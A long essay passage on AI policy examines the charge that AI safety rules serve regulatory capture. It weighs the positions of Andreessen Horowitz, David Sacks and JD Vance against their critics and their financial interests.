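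The firm blamed safety groups more openly in September 2025, when Matt Perault, its head of AI policy, and Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, gave a history of the debate in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*. McCune said that testimony by chief executives had frightened Congress in 2023. He also blamed effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement whose donors funded much of the work on AI safety. He said they had spent ten years and large sums influencing think tanks and non-profits, and that this money "dwarfed" the AI industry's political spending, but he gave no figures. He did not say that the executives and the altruists had worked together, so his account is closer to Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists than to a conspiracy. Perault said he thought the officials who wanted strict rules had acted in good faith, because they believed government had regulated social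 media too late and wanted to do better with AI.

### Regulating use instead of development

The firm would instead regulate how people use AI and leave model development alone. In July 2024, its founders objected to rules based on technology instead of its application. Perault (2025) explained the principle most fully the following January, in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. He wrote that the law punishes murderers whatever weapon they use and doesn't separately regulate how people make hammers. Similarly, developers of the internet's basic protocols were free to build, while anyone who broke the law through a website was liable. He wanted governments to enforce existing laws on fraud, civil rights and unfair trade practices, and to train prosecutors to handle AI cases. New laws, he argued, should address risks for which there is evidence, and their benefits should exceed their costs,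 including any harm to competition.

In a guide to liability law, a16z calls rules on AI development a "bank shot", meaning that they reach their target indirectly. The firm argues that prosecuting fraud deals with it directly, while making every developer assess whether somebody might commit fraud takes startups' time and money and may prevent very little. Perault's example was a Colorado law that requires companies to determine whether their use of AI is high-risk and, if so, usually to assess its impact. He preferred a proposal that simply confirmed it was illegal to use AI to break the state's anti-discrimination law.

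The firm also doubts that legislators can define the models they want to regulate. Many developers start from an open-weight model and train it further, which makes it unclear whether a threshold should count the original training, the additional training or both. a16z concludes that training cost is a poor measure of a developer's size. In January 2026, a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, by Perault and two colleagues, added that rules on model development are easy to evade and soon become obsolete.

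This argument is strong for fraud and discrimination, where there is an identifiable offender and the conduct is already illegal. It is much weaker for the severe risks that safety rules addressed. Under the firm's 2025 principle, a developer would have no specific duty to test, before releasing a new model, whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. It would also have no duty to report alarming results to the government or to protect the model's parameters from theft. The law would still punish a terrorist who used the model, but only after the attack, and some terrorists do not expect to survive. If a model did damage on its own inside the company training it, there would be no criminal user to prosecute. Victims could sue the developer for negligence, which gives it some reason to be careful, but they could not recover more than the company and its insurers can pay.

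The hammer is also a convenient example, because governments do regulate how some other products are made, including explosives and medicines. Since the 1960s, the United States has set safety standards for the design of cars in addition to rules for driving them. Horowitz could point out that those standards came decades after the first mass-produced cars. That is a good argument for waiting if early accidents are small enough to learn from, but people who fear an engineered pandemic doubt that it would be that small.

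Perault accepted part of the objection. When his interviewer asked whether advances in AI might make rules on use insufficient, with bioterrorism as an example, he said it was "conceivable", and that existing law was a good place to start but probably not where policy would end. He compared prevention to predicting which citizens are likely to commit crimes and acting against them in advance. The comparison does not work well, because testing a product before its release does not restrict anyone based on a forecast about their character. More usefully, he suggested that new rules should depend on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do without it. But measuring that risk requires testing the most capable models, and if rules covered only use, their developers could decline to take part.

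### The firm's interests and its spending

Dave Karpf, who teaches media and public affairs at George Washington University, responded within a week in *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (Karpf, 2024). He wrote that the firm had put nearly $50 million into political action committees since announcing in December 2023 that it would support "techno-optimist" candidates. Most of the money went to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's largest political committee, which spent $10 million against Katie Porter and $2 million against Jamaal Bowman, both Democratic members of Congress, in their primaries. Karpf argued that the firm simply promotes its portfolio. In his view, it wants light regulation of crypto and AI because it invests in both, and it opposes Big Tech only where Big Tech competes with its companies. He added that the firm is happy to sell those companies to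 Big Tech, because that is how investors get their money out.

Karpf's spending figures suggest that AI safety rules were not the firm's chief worry in the first half of 2024. If they had been, less of its money would probably have gone to a crypto committee. The figures don't include what the founders gave to Trump. Chapman and Allison (2024), in *Andreessen Horowitz founders the latest to stake Trump*, reported on the day of the endorsement that the founders planned to donate a significant amount to his campaign.

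Karpf goes too far in saying that the agenda has nothing to do with innovation or technology. Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups, so it would want them to do well whether or not its agenda was right. Its financial interest therefore does not refute its argument, and the same applies to labs that ask for safety rules. If a financial interest were enough to discredit a position, it would discredit both the firm's case against regulation and OpenAI's case for it.

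The firm replies that nobody else was speaking for startups. Perault said reading the agenda made him notice an "empty seat" in policy meetings, where people would propose another disclosure requirement without asking how a tiny company could comply. Many of the firm's portfolio companies have no general counsel or head of policy. He also recalled that the White House negotiated voluntary commitments on frontier AI with a handful of companies, without other developers present. On self-interest, he said the firm's funds run for ten years, so it loses money if people come to distrust AI products. He told Lawfare that the aim was a level playing field, not special favours for small companies.

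A startup with five employees plausibly has no lobbyist, but Andreessen Horowitz had access to senior political figures. By the time of the July podcast, its founders had met Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary, though not Biden, and had spent three hours at dinner with Trump. A venture capital firm also represents startups imperfectly, because it speaks mainly for those it has invested in. For instance, a startup that would rather challenge Google than be bought by it may want strict merger control.

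The firm had also invested in frontier labs. Press reports in April 2023 named it among the buyers of OpenAI shares. In May 2024 Elon Musk's xAI listed it among the investors in a $6 billion funding round, and that September it joined a $1 billion investment in Safe Superintelligence, a company co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Licensing that protected existing labs might have protected some of these investments, yet the firm opposed it, which is slight evidence against the simplest version of Karpf's charge. But the firm had also invested in Mistral, whose open-weight models were more exposed to rules on development, and Andreessen sat on the board of Meta, which had the same exposure.

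These stakes make it harder to say what Little Tech is. In its recommendations for the Trump administration's AI action plan, a16z wrote that all the recent cutting-edge AI products had come from startups, not Big Tech incumbents. That can only be true if OpenAI and Anthropic count as startups. Yet Perault listed OpenAI with Microsoft, Meta and Google among the giants that startups have to compete with.

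Many of the firm's other AI investments are in applications. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, surveyed 18 of its most criticised investments for the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. They included companion apps linked to suicide, a network of fake accounts that posts AI-generated advertisements, and a site hosting thousands of models for making deepfakes, most of them of identifiable women. Strict regulation of harmful use would fall on companies like these. The firm's support for such regulation could be sincere, or the firm could expect weak enforcement. Karpf noted that the Federal Trade Commission was already using existing law against companies that made false claims about AI, and he believed the agenda was partly a campaign against that agency. The founders complained about aggressive regulators in 2024, but by 2025 Perault was asking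 governments to put more resources into enforcement, which is more consistent with support for regulating harmful use.

### A joint statement with Microsoft

On 1 November 2024, four days before the presidential election, the firm published a joint statement with Microsoft, the incumbent backing OpenAI. The firm's two founders signed it with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its president, Brad Smith. *AI for Startups* (Horowitz, Smith and colleagues, 2024) said that Little Tech and Big Tech could work together on public policy. It called for regulation that focuses on "the application and misuse of technology", and only where the benefits outweigh the costs, including unnecessary burdens on startups. It also called for public pools of data, protection for open-source models, and copyright law that lets developers train models on published work.

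Microsoft conceded more than Andreessen Horowitz in their joint statement. Fourteen months earlier, Microsoft's Brad Smith had endorsed a licensing agency before the Senate, but the statement he signed did not mention licences and warned against new barriers to forming businesses. Most of it repeated what Andreessen Horowitz already believed, although it omitted the firm's complaint about blocked acquisitions.

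The two companies could agree because some startups are Microsoft's customers and others are its competitors. Nadella and Smith described startups building their products on infrastructure that "only a Big Tech company with our scope and size can afford". Light regulation would benefit both Microsoft and a startup that rents its computers to run a medical app. A startup trying to train a better model than OpenAI's would be regulated as lightly as its much richer rival.

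The statement weakens the contrast on which the July text depends. If Microsoft wanted safety rules to keep out competitors, it had no reason to sign. Perhaps it wanted them in 2023 and decided by late 2024 that licensing was no longer politically possible, but that would mean Microsoft held this position for a time, not that incumbents inherently want such rules. When an incumbent and a large investor jointly ask for lighter rules, Carpenter and Moss's idea of corrosive capture is at least as relevant as Stigler's barriers to entry.

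On the a16z podcast the following year, Perault said that big companies and startups had disagreed about licensing, had since come to agree on much, and might be about to disagree again. He said the firm supports whoever agrees with its agenda and does not oppose a policy just because large companies like it. That position is reasonable, but it means a company's size is a poor guide to whether it wants safety rules.

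### Proposals to Congress up to 2026

From 2025 the firm put much of its effort into a national standard that would override some state laws. a16z argued that a patchwork of state laws may burden large platforms but has "the power to cripple Little Tech", because a startup has to take engineers off its product to comply. It therefore wanted the federal government to make the laws on the design, construction and performance of models. This is in tension with a slogan against regulating development. In practice the firm would stop states from regulating development and then oppose most of what Congress might do to regulate it. Nearly 300 state lawmakers signed a letter against efforts to curtail state AI laws, according to The Daily Upside.

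*A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which the firm published in late 2025, made nine proposals. It accepted more regulation than the slogan suggests, including parental controls and other protections for minors. Developers of the more powerful base models would have to publish "model facts" covering the maker, release date, training period, intended uses, languages and licence, though none of these would show whether the model is dangerous.

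The firm goes further on catastrophic risk in the roadmap, suggesting that a federal technical office could test models for their usefulness in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and for the ability to evade human control. Horowitz had dismissed such worries in 2024 with his analogy of a car that nobody can control. But the firm does not say that a developer must submit its model, or what should happen if a model does badly. It also says that AI creates no new net risk in cybersecurity because it helps defenders as well as attackers. That assumes the two sides benefit equally, which is the kind of thing the tests are meant to check.

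The White House released its own legislative framework in 2026. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* lists seven areas it covers, including child protection, workforce development and overriding certain state laws. McCune and Perault welcomed the framework in a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, partly because it had few rules on AI development. They also extended the capture argument to proposals not described as licensing. Perault said that if government required models to reach a set score on an official test before release, a few companies would come to shape the test in their favour. McCune had the same fear about a body in which the ten largest labs write standards for a regulator to approve.

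This account of capture is much more precise than the one in the July text, because it specifies who would bend which rule and how. The pair then applied it to milder measures. Perault objected even to voluntary certification if it brought protection from lawsuits, since startups might find it harder to qualify. McCune opposed federal safety reporting modeled on SB 53, which California passed in 2025, because the companies with the most lawyers can comply most easily. But SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the firm itself prefers revenue to training cost as a measure of size.

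Perault had already responded to the assurance, which he often heard, that exemptions would leave a rule covering only three or five companies. He said the firm wants startups to compete at the frontier too, and does not want policy to assume that only a few companies will ever be there. The same objection applied to Altman's licences. But a company covered by SB 53's main duties has revenue of half a billion dollars and can afford lawyers, so the argument no longer concerns five-person startups.

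In June 2026 the Trump administration made Anthropic switch off two of its models and OpenAI limit the release of another. Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* had compared the administration's oversight plans with the voluntary testing arranged under Biden and judged them worse. Masnick wrote at the end of June that Andreessen and Horowitz had said nothing about the restrictions, and concluded that they had only ever wanted access and power. The fact that the restrictions fell on large labs and not on startups does not easily explain the silence, because Perault had rejected the idea that startups need not worry about rules for a few frontier companies. Andreessen was by then also one of the president's official advisers on science and technology, according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)*. That role gave him an ordinary reason to keep any objections private.

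## David Sacks and the All-In podcast

Like Andreessen and Horowitz, David Sacks first made the accusation from outside government, but he kept making it during more than a year as the president's adviser on AI. He had been chief operating officer of PayPal and founded the workplace network Yammer before starting a venture capital firm, Craft Ventures. He hosts *All-In*, a podcast about business and politics, with the investors Jason Calacanis, Chamath Palihapitiya and David Friedberg.

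### What Sacks said before the election

The podcast took up regulatory capture three days after Altman proposed AI licensing to the Senate. The notes for its 19 May episode list a segment on Altman "playing chess with regulators" and another on the "regulatory capture angle" (All-In, 2023). According to the unsigned *All-In E129* (All-In Podcast Summary, 2023), Palihapitiya favoured thoughtful oversight, while Sacks saw Altman's proposal as regulatory capture. Friedberg thought regulation would get harder because models were becoming smaller and spreading widely.

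The chess comparison implies planning, so Sacks was making the claim about motive. If Friedberg's point is right, it counts against the claim about effect, because a licence that small developers can ignore does not protect OpenAI from them. Bill Gurley's talk on regulatory capture followed at the podcast's conference that September.

Sacks thought some fear of AI was reasonable. In a 2024 post that many safety researchers would have agreed with, he called AI a wonderful tool but artificial general intelligence "a potential successor species", and said there was something unsettling about OpenAI making its creation an explicit mission.

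By the autumn, Sacks sounded more dismissive, at least to one listener. Khandelwal (2024), in *David Sacks, the AI threat is not *necessarily* overblown*, understood him to say on the podcast that the existential threat was largely speculative and that people often used it to justify unnecessary regulation, which is the pretext claim. Khandelwal warned that this was a personal interpretation and that Sacks might have meant something else. The two positions are compatible, since someone can think that a future system might replace humanity and also that politicians are using the idea to pass bad rules for current systems.

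### The podcast and the Trump campaign

AI safety had little to do with Sacks's part in the 2024 campaign. On 6 June he and Palihapitiya hosted a fundraiser for Trump at Sacks's house in San Francisco, reportedly raising about $12 million. Sacks endorsed Trump the same day, citing the economy, the war in Ukraine, the border and the prosecutions of Trump. Two weeks later *All-In* released an interview with Trump, which made news mainly for his promise of green cards to foreigners who graduate from American colleges.

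Sacks spoke at the Republican convention in Milwaukee on 15 July, the day Trump chose Vance as his running mate. He attacked Biden over Ukraine and criticized Democrats over crime and homelessness in San Francisco. *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (Lai and Lowenkron, 2024) includes a photograph of him with Vance in the hall that day. When Trump appointed him AI and crypto czar in December, the announcement said that Sacks would steer the country away from "Big Tech bias and censorship" but did not mention safety rules.

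The campaign gave Sacks influence. Goldman (2025), in *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan*, traces Trump's alliance with Silicon Valley to the support of podcasting venture capitalists. In July 2025 *All-In* co-hosted the Washington event at which Trump presented his plan for AI, described in Goldman's headline as a "surreal fusion of podcast and policy". Sacks was now expressing an opinion he had offered in 2023 as one of four hosts in his new role as the president's adviser on AI.

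### The "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex"

In office, Sacks accused many more people. In late spring 2025, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Amodei publicly opposed it. Anthropic had recently hired several people who had worked on AI under Biden. Around the same time, Barack Obama shared a newspaper article about AI and jobs that reported a warning from Amodei.

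Sacks told Republicans that Obama's post was no accident and was part of an "influence operation". He said its organisers were "Effective Altruist" billionaires who had long funded left-wing causes and wanted "Global AI Governance", which he called a power grab by bureaucrats. He named the network the "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex". He has also called it the "doomer industrial complex", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. "Doomer" is a mocking word for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe.

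This combined the broadest version of the alliance claim with the pretext claim. In 2023 Sacks had accused one chief executive of outwitting regulators. Two years later his targets included donors, a lab, former officials and a former president, and he accused them of seeking political control as well as market share.

*All-In* covered the same subject in an episode from about that time. The hosts said that Anthropic's warnings coincided with its fundraising, that effective altruists had manufactured the appearance of public concern, and that before Trump's victory the country had been on a path to letting two or three companies control AI. They also said several times that existential risk from AI was real. One host put the chance that China would win the AI race at 30 per cent and the chance of an existential catastrophe lower.

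### Mowshowitz's reply

Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI blogger who fears that AI could kill everyone, answered the episode point by point in June 2025. His transcript mostly does not identify the speakers, so some of the claims he rebuts may have come from Sacks's co-hosts.

Mowshowitz answered the motive claim by saying the hosts had the labs' behaviour backwards. By his account, OpenAI and Anthropic had for some time been playing down existential risk in public, and Anthropic gave only measured support to any regulation. It had obtained major changes that softened SB 1047 and still declined to endorse it. People in the safety movement resented this and thought the company had sold out. If so, Anthropic was serving its commercial interests by playing down danger rather than by fearmongering. Part of this rests on what Mowshowitz says he knows of the labs' private beliefs, which outsiders cannot check.

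Mowshowitz responded to the alliance claim by saying that Sacks had combined groups with little in common. He said the people who worry that AI will take jobs are mostly different people from those who worry that it will cause human extinction, and neither group is the same as those who want AI to reflect progressive politics. The hosts had blamed the safety movement for Google's image generator drawing a black George Washington, but Mowshowitz said Google had made that mistake on its own. He also pointed out that Anthropic employed Republican-aligned policy staff alongside the former Biden officials.

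The hosts had accused Anthropic and Open Philanthropy of wanting to pause AI development. Mowshowitz called this plainly false and said a pause would damage Anthropic. His reply is now partly out of date, because in August 2026 Amodei supported a proposal to control the pace of the most advanced models, although he wanted to leave developers who were catching up unconstrained.

Sacks also argued in June 2025 that DeepSeek's model release that January had refuted the doomers' claims that the United States was years ahead of China and that China would slow down if America did. This is a fair criticism of anyone who claimed a lead of years, though Mowshowitz maintained that America was still ahead. The release did not refute the claim about slowing down, as he observed, because the United States never slowed down and so nobody learned what China would have done. Sacks added that many doomers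 had tried to ban American models now in use. Mowshowitz replied that very few people had proposed this, and that he and others worried about AI had criticised them for it.

Mowshowitz is less convincing about the hosts' own motives. He was "very confident" that they knew some of their claims were false, but he had no more evidence of what they were thinking than Sacks had of Anthropic's motives.

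He also focuses mostly on the conspiracy, which Sacks's case does not need. Open Philanthropy paid for much of the safety movement's work, and people moved between the groups it funded, the labs and the government. An official who hears the same warning from five organisations may take it for five independent judgments when the five share a donor and many of their assumptions. That can distort policy even if nobody coordinates. Mowshowitz replied that industry lobbyists, including those of Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, spend far more. That may well be true, but it doesn't make the safety groups more independent of each other.

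This modest version of the charge is worth taking seriously, but it describes a lobby with a large donor, which is common in Washington. Even if it is true, the warnings could still be correct, and it gives no reason to think the donor wanted to protect Anthropic from startups.

In August 2025 Sacks took a calmer line. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports that he wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", because five large American companies were competing vigorously and no single one had taken control. He admitted that this could change. The post is good evidence against the fear that one lab would soon pull far ahead of the others. It has no bearing on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a risk that is no lower with five companies competing than with one.

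### The quarrel with Anthropic in October 2025

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay in October 2025 about being both hopeful about AI and afraid of it. 404 Media quotes him as calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Clark thought people could learn to live with the creature only if they admitted it was real. He asked AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns.

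Sacks replied with the post about a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Pietsch (2025) reported on 14 October, in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, that he went on to call Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". This added a claim about harm to startups and blamed one company for the laws of many states.

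Clark's essay about fear is poor evidence of a plan to hold back competitors. He asked for openness from companies like his own, and nothing in the passages that Sacks's critics and supporters shared would have kept a startup out of the market. Anthropic had supported SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers, which the governor had signed two weeks earlier, so Sacks could argue that the essay was part of a longer campaign. But "principally responsible" greatly overstates Anthropic's role in state AI laws. Many of those laws deal with matters such as deepfakes and discrimination rather than catastrophe, and the Colorado law that Perault chose as his example of a burden on startups is about discrimination.

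Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack "perplexing" and that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. His conciliatory answer did not address the accusation, because a company can agree with the government about data centres and still want rules that hurt its rivals.

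Amodei answered more fully a week later. Fortune (2025) reports that he rebutted "inaccurate claims" about the company's positions and used Vance's words against Sacks, agreeing with the vice president that AI policy should increase the good uses of the technology and limit the harmful ones. He also said that Anthropic had no reason to damage startups, because tens of thousands of them were its customers. This argument is strong for most startups but weaker for the few that train their own large models, since they compete with Anthropic and buy little from it. SB 53's revenue threshold partly addresses that concern.

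### Open-weight models and the "Trojan horse"

Sacks left the White House post in March 2026, when his permitted days as a temporary government employee ran out. He no longer ran AI policy day to day, but Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, reports that he became co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology.

Policy then moved away from Sacks's position, and by May the administration was considering testing frontier models before release. Sacks resisted this in an interview with Fox Business. *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* quotes him as saying that AI had become "the new climate change", an imminent catastrophe with very little evidence behind it. He also described Mythos, a model made by Anthropic, as "at the level of a cyber weapon". These opinions are hard to reconcile, because if Anthropic had built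 something that dangerous, at least its warnings about cyberattacks were not a pretext. Sacks did say that he was open to evidence and that government should act on a real problem.

In July the heads of the leading companies published competing plans. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body with federal oversight, and that Amodei asked for mandatory safety testing. Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support from several companies, including OpenAI and Google, for a letter in favour of open-weight models.

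Hassabis's plan resembled FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves under a government agency's supervision. On *All-In* on 21 August, Sacks called the idea a "Trojan horse". Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) sets out his reasoning. Companies first agree on voluntary standards and pre-release testing, which legislators later make compulsory. Regulators then insist, in the name of equal treatment, that open and closed models meet the same standards. An open-weight model fails them because nobody can monitor it centrally or withdraw it after release, and regulators could end up having it "shut off".

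Sacks's argument is strongest here because it holds even if everyone involved is sincere. It requires only a rule based on the assumption that the developer keeps control of the model. The first step is also realistic. Axios noted that Hassabis's voluntary reviews could eventually become binding rules, and its *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed that the big labs already had the lawyers and security teams for a complex certification process, while startups and open-source developers did not.

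The step about identical standards is doubtful. In a post on X on 15 August, Amodei backed more rigorous tests for models at the frontier than for those behind it, with open-weight models facing tests as they get close. SmarterX quotes his denial that Anthropic had ever "advocated for a ban on open weights models", and reports that he considers those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Under such a system, most open-weight models would avoid the outcome Sacks predicts. The exceptions would be the most capable ones, which are the ones that could take customers from Anthropic.

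The dispute is therefore about what should happen when a strong open-weight model fails a test. Nobody can recall such a model after its release, which Sacks treats as a reason the standard is unfair. It is also the main reason to test before release, since a developer can do nothing about a danger discovered afterwards. A regulator could reasonably block a model that gives real help with biological weapons, but not one that merely lacks a monitoring system. Sacks's prediction of a ban assumes that regulators would block models for lacking such a system. No such ban had followed by early December 2026, although he was describing a process that would take years.

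Some evidence supported Sacks's suspicion that incumbents would shape the tests. SmarterX reports that the White House's cyber office sent a draft of its testing arrangements to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits by the start of August. Carpenter and Moss would want to see those edits. If they made other developers wait longer for review, Sacks would have much better evidence than any he offered against Clark's essay. If they shortened the review for everyone or only corrected technical errors, the companies would have been commenting on rules that apply to them, as companies usually do.

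### "Too powerful to centralize"

Amodei's post of 15 August began as a reply to another investor, Gavin Baker. Baker had said on *All-In* that, according to people he trusted, Amodei had remarked that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's head of communications called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker then thanked an Anthropic employee for setting the record straight, but said the larger issue was that serious people in Silicon Valley believed the story because it fitted Amodei's public message. Claims about motives often survive this way. The reported remark was hearsay, and after the company denied it, the fact that people found it plausible was treated as evidence instead.

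Amodei said that people in Silicon Valley too readily equate regulation with capture. He argued that fair institutions can spread power, and compared them to courts, which protect weak people better than a mob does. He slightly exaggerated when he claimed that SB 53 completely exempts smaller companies, because a smaller company that trains a model above the compute threshold must still publish some information about it and report serious incidents.

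Amodei's more important argument was that AI concentrates power whether or not anyone regulates it, because training and running the best models takes enormous computing power. He argued that opening the weights helps only a little, since the advantage then passes to whoever owns the most chips. Sacks replied in a post that Fortune quotes, saying Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", whereas "we believe it is too powerful to centralize".

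Evidence could settle this disagreement. If the cost of computing keeps the number of frontier companies small, abolishing every safety rule would still leave only a handful, and Sacks's policy would not deliver the distribution he wants. In his own "Goldilocks" post, Sacks counted only five American companies at the frontier, at a time when hardly any federal rules applied to them. But if cheap imitation keeps letting newcomers catch up, as DeepSeek did, a testing queue could matter a great deal, because a delay of months might make a challenger miss its chance.

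Sacks predicted such queues when he said that a regulator would become "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans wait to get driving licences. Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, although each must follow more rules than a frontier lab faces at the federal level. He accepted that large chains probably comply more easily, but thought the public was still better off with food safety rules. This is a fair defence of regulation in general, but a restaurant costs much less to open than a frontier lab, so the number of restaurants is weak evidence of whether a fixed cost or a delay would deter a new AI competitor.

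### Sacks's own interests

Critics accused Sacks himself of regulatory capture. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* said he worried about regulatory capture but not about "his regulatory capture". Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, says in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) that he had extensive investments in AI and cryptocurrency and steered policy to benefit the industry. He was able to stay at Craft Ventures while he served. Officials normally may not work on matters that affect their own holdings, but the White House gave him waivers.

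The New York Times reported in late 2025 that Sacks still had stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI. His co-hosts defended him on the podcast that December. According to StationLM's *OpenAI's Code Red, Sacks vs New York Times, New Poverty Line?*, they stressed that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of investments to take the job. Both claims can be true, since someone with a very large portfolio could sell that much and still have many investments left.

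Sacks's financial interests matter most where the public has to take his word for something. His claim that Anthropic planned its warnings for effect is a judgment about other people's intentions, and listeners should discount it because he has invested in companies that gain from light regulation and cheap models. His portfolio is irrelevant to his claim that nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, because anyone can check that. The same goes for his opponents. Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic in October 2025 as "one of the good guys", is a partner at a venture firm that had invested in it.

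The conflict of interest also raises a question about Sacks's conduct in office, whether or not he was right about Anthropic. An investor who directs government policy on his own industry is closer to the old academic meaning of capture than a lab that publishes an essay. To prove capture, critics would still have to show that policy moved away from the public interest and that Sacks or his industry caused the move. That is hard because Republicans had already promised to repeal Biden's order five months before Trump appointed him. The administration's turn towards testing soon after he left suggests that his presence made some difference, but by then it was also dealing with models that Sacks himself compared to weapons.

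## JD Vance's 2024 statements

JD Vance gave the most quoted version of the argument about incumbents on 11 July 2024, in a question to a witness at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing. He was a first-term senator at the time and became Trump's running mate four days later. His statement was milder than most later accounts of it.

### The question to Morgan Reed

The hearing was about a federal privacy law and how AI made the need for one more urgent, so most questions concerned personal data. Miller (2024) published a lightly edited record in *Transcript* the next day. Vance began by saying that he worried about a number of issues as AI developed, but he described only one, that more believable chatbots could help predators reach children online. He called it a real concern that both parties shared.

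Vance then said he feared that this "legitimate concern" was justifying overregulation that would "entrench the tech incumbents that we already have" and make it harder for new companies to innovate. He said that chief executives, especially those of larger technology companies that already had an advantage in AI, very often came to talk about terrible safety dangers and urged Congress to regulate as quickly as possible. He worried that rules made "under duress from the current incumbents" would benefit those incumbents and not consumers.

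Vance said outright that he worried regulation sought by executives of leading AI companies would benefit those companies. He only hinted that this was why the executives wanted it, by pointing out that they were already ahead. His worry would apply equally to executives who sincerely feared AI, because they would still tend to propose rules their own companies could live with. Vance did not accuse any safety group or mention any charity, donor or researcher.

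Vance also did not claim that safety concerns were a pretext, although his words on this point are harder to interpret. The concern he called legitimate was about children and chatbots, whereas the chief executives had mostly talked about other risks, such as biological weapons and systems that escape human control. When he spoke of "terrible safety dangers", he may have been mocking their warnings or just summarising them, and his other remarks that day do not make clear which.

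He also named no company, bill or rule. That makes his claim hard to test, because whether a rule entrenches incumbents depends on what it requires. A licence that takes a year to get could ruin a startup, while a duty to report very large training runs to the government would cost it almost nothing. Vance gave a reason to read proposals carefully but had not yet shown that any of them would entrench incumbents.

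In his second question, which got much less attention, Vance asked Reed which states had handled data privacy well. He said one benefit of the federal system was that Congress could learn from clever and stupid state laws before imposing a national regime. Applied to AI, this reasoning would support letting California try SB 1047, though Vance was speaking only of privacy. The administration he later joined instead wanted to override certain state AI laws.

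### Reed's answer and Apple's money

Morgan Reed, president of the App Association, a trade group for small and medium-sized software developers, told Vance that he completely agreed. But his explanation suggested that the executives were motivated more by caution than by scheming. He said that any company with large compliance resources looks for ways to make sure it is ready to comply, and that the biggest companies face risks in the billions and trillions of dollars. He then described how AI could help a shop owner, for example by searching three years of accounts for stock bought at the wrong time.

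Reed was blunter with other senators. He told Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, that if a federal agency licensed large language models, it would be no surprise if the licences went to companies worth trillions. He told John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, that licensing rewards whoever has the most lawyers and leaves three to five comfortable competitors.

This prediction about licensing is reasonable, but the effect on Reed's members would mostly have been indirect. His examples were an Iowa company whose software helps farmers manage pigs and an Atlanta startup that makes fitness trackers. Neither would have needed the kind of licence Altman had proposed, but both would have suffered if licensing left them with fewer or more expensive models to build on. Reed told Schmitt that his members need large platforms and that he wanted large language models to succeed, so on this question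 his members were closer to customers of the incumbents than to rivals.

Reed's testimony on privacy complicates the usual answer to the effect claim, which is to exempt small firms. The privacy bill before Congress exempted them, which Reed called a "non-starter". The bill would have protected the companies it covered from state privacy laws, but exempt businesses would have had to follow 19 different state laws. Exemptions in AI safety bills did not have this drawback in 2024. SB 1047 gave the developers it covered no protection from other states' laws, so a startup lost nothing by being exempt.

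Reed was also a less independent voice for small companies than his title suggested. In September 2022 Bloomberg reported, citing four former employees, that the vast majority of the association's money came from Apple, and that Apple shaped the group's positions from behind the scenes without being a member. The Star reprinted the story as *Apple flexes muscle as quiet power behind app developer group* (2022). The association confirmed only that Apple supplied more than half of its funding, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple provides the majority of The App Association's funding* (2022). Reed told Bloomberg that the idea of the association fronting for Apple "doesn't pass the laugh test".

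The figures were almost two years old when Reed testified, and the share may have changed. If it was still similar, Vance had asked about the power of incumbents, and Reed, who answered him, led an organisation that depended on funding from one of the largest companies in the world. This does not make the answer wrong. Apple was behind in AI and had not asked for licences, so it had no obvious stake in the part of Reed's testimony that people quoted. But critics used the same sort of evidence against safety groups with funding from people close to the labs, and anyone who thinks such funding discredits those groups should be at least as wary of Reed.

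Apple's interest was more visible on antitrust. At the same hearing, Reed called a proposed Federal Trade Commission rule on merger filings "terrible" and said the agency was in effect capping a startup's success at $119 million. That figure was roughly the deal size above which companies had to notify the government, not a limit on the price. In 2025 The App Association also objected that the proposed remedies in the search antitrust case against Google were too broad. Google paid Apple billions of dollars a year to be the default search engine on iPhones, and Vance wanted to break Google up.

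Vance questioned only Reed. Another witness, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, had already told Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, that some big technology companies were arguing in policy papers that regulators should ignore how models are trained and look only at what they produce. Kak, who did not name the companies, thought this would benefit only them. If she was right, some incumbents were lobbying for much the same thing as Andreessen Horowitz, and the executives Vance had noticed did not represent all large companies.

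### How the remark grew

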